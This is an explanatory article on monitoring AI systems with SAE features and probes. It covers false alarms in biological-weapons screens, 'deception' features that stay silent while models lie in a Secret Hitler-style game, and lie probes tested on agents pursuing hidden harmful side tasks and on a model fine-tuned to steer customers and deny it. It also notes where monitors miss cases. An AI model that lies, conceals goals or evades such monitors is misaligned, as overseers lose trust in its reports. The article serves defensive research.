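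Feature 480 seems to respond to different events in different tasks, even though its overall record makes it look like an excellent failure detector. Of its 30 attempts, 29 failed, and they came from four different tasks. In two moka pot tasks, it seems to fire when the gripper reaches the pot and gets stuck. In a microwave task, it fires during ordinary progress, while the robot carries a mug towards the open door. An alarm threshold set on the moka pot tasks could therefore raise false alarms on the microwave task.

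The evidence for this change of meaning is weak. A vision-language model wrote the descriptions, and a second model used them to predict where the feature would be active in new clips, with an AUC between 0.56 and 0.72. With 24 clips per description, each AUC could be off by about 0.2. Rogers and colleagues treat individual descriptions as hypotheses.

Three other features had the same record of 29 failures in 30, but all their attempts came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA failed at that task 88% of the time, so 30 random attempts at it would include about 26 failures. These features may mostly detect the task rather than failure. To check, a builder should compare failures with successes within each task, then set the threshold on some tasks and test it on the others.

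### Harmless cases with the failures' vocabulary

The last test measures false alarms rather than misses. Virologists, novelists and gamers use words that also appear in requests for biological weapons, and a screen that has learned those words will flag their messages.

Streaming probes are especially prone to this. They score a conversation token by token so that an operator can stop an answer midway, but the training labels apply only to whole conversations. According to He and colleagues, earlier designs combined the token scores so that a few very high ones could decide the outcome, and one alarming term could be enough to flag a conversation. Their probe instead averages scores over short windows of 16 tokens and takes the mean of the eight highest windows. Training also penalizes uneven scores across a harmless conversation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe raised coverage by 35.55%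 relative to strong streaming baselines, even though the baseline AUC was already 97.4%. If that is a proportional gain, it would raise a coverage of 50% to about 68%.

The problem is clearest when the harmless cases are also about biology. One test compared attacks with ordinary conversations on all subjects, and another used biological conversations for both the harmful and the harmless cases. On the same scale as the table of chemistry scores, a probe design that Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini scored 93.4% on the first test and 19.6% on the second. The probe that He and colleagues designed themselves scored 96.0% and 68.3%.

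They also built a test that any builder could copy. A language model wrote a prompt for each pairing of 64 terms for dangerous agents and toxins with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. They kept the 448 prompts that a second model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on these than on the main tests, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Most probes also flagged people who wanted advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. The new probe had fewer such problems but still performed poorly on long professional conversations full of technical terms. These conversations are harder than the 448 prompts, which excluded anything that looked even slightly suspicious.

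A screen's overall false-alarm rate is a sum over kinds of users, weighted by their share of prompts, just as its coverage is a sum over causes. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 0.05% of everyday prompts and 10% of prompts from biologists, who send 0.5% of all prompts. The overall rate is about 0.1%, or 1,000 false alarms per million prompts. If the operator then sells the system to universities and biologists' share of prompts rises to 10%, the rate rises to about 1%, and reviewers get more than 10,000 false alarms per million prompts.

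### Whether "deception" features fire on deception

An operator might hope to use an SAE feature labelled "deception" to screen for lying. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda* with a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*. A model plays a hidden leader who wins if elected president, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

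In a Gemma 2 model, features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" and "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. It might fire in any game with secret roles, so a builder would need to know how often it fires when players tell the truth before using it as a screen. The team also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying. Turning down a banana feature did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

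DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and they ran only 2 to 30 games per model. One plausible explanation is that the features stand for text about deception, such as a news story on fraud, which a liar has no reason to produce. In a second experiment, on insider trading, the researchers ignored the labels and ranked features by how much each differed between cases where the model traded and cases where it refused. The features separated the two groups fairly well. But the top ones they list concern trading, regulation and quantity fields rather than dishonesty, so the pattern may be specific to this scenario.

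The labels on the test cases can be wrong too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only have learned a reflex. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part, and the Secret Agenda prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is honest.

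Suppose 100 test transcripts are labeled "deceptive", but 70 are role-play and 30 are strategic deception. A detector that flags only the 30 strategic cases has a measured coverage of 30%, while one that flags only the 70 role-play cases has 70%, so a builder would choose the second.

Smith and colleagues suggest checking how the behaviour changes when the situation does. For example, a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may have learned a trick. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't reasoning about what the owner believes. The researchers also discuss looking for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, which avoids the question of intent. They think this may help but expect mostly similar difficulties, though they are less confident about that.

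Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, took this second route. They trained probes on roughly 153,000 transcripts, about half of them with lies that contradict something earlier in the transcript, so that a label doesn't depend on guessing a model's beliefs. They then tested the probes on new kinds of cases. On agents secretly pursuing a harmful side task, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probes caught more of the harmful steps than language-model monitors that read the agent's actions. On false answers by Chinese models to politically sensitive questions, the AUC was at least 98% for all but the smallest model, even though nothing in the transcript itself revealed the lie. These results are much better than the invented screen's on held-out causes, and they support using large, varied training sets. But for the side tasks the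 team set the threshold on the same harmless steps it used for testing, so the result doesn't show that a threshold chosen in advance would perform as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows why the labels remain uncertain. They fine-tuned a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users of the free service. At a 2% false-alarm rate, a probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Either the screen misses almost everything after a small change to the prompt, or it correctly passes honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues lean towards the second reading, because the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users.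 A similar explanation has some support in another model, whose denials the probe caught much better once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Still, a builder who always accepts this explanation could explain away any miss as an honest statement.

One readable score measures how much more likely a model is to admit lying than to deny it when asked whether it answered truthfully. Across eight models with hidden goals, the score did as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. On agents with side tasks, the best probes caught more than the score did.

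### When to refit, and from what records

Some changes need only a new threshold. If the number of flags rises and reviewers find more of the same harmless cases, the operator can reset the threshold on recent traffic, as Dória and Campos did with healthy runs. If a screen usually raises 1,000 flags a month and the flags are independent, the monthly count will vary by about 32 by chance, so a month with 1,200 is worth investigating.

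If failures start to come from a new cause that the screen never flags, its coverage falls but the number of cases it flags stays the same. The operator should therefore refit the rule, reconsidering which features it uses, whenever developers replace or retrain the model, the system gets new tools or a new kind of user, or someone finds a missed failure from an unlisted cause. A system optimised against a screen may also stop triggering the screen but continue to fail.

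After a model update, the builder can retry the old harmful prompts, but the new version may refuse them, which leaves no failures to detect. The builder can instead feed the old transcripts, including the harmful answers, through the new model and read its activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results give some support for this, because their probes worked on the monitored models' own behavior even though other models had written nearly all of the training transcripts.

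For all of this, the operator must have kept full transcripts or recordings, since nobody can compute a new feature from old scores. The operator also needs to record which versions of the model, SAE, rule and threshold were in use for each case. For every failure, the operator should record its cause, the incident it belongs to, and whether the screen, a user or a random check found it. Randomly checked cases also need a recorded sampling rate so that the builder can weight them correctly. If the operator sets aside some failures from each cause and never uses them for fitting, the builder can test both the old and new rules on them before deciding whether to switch.
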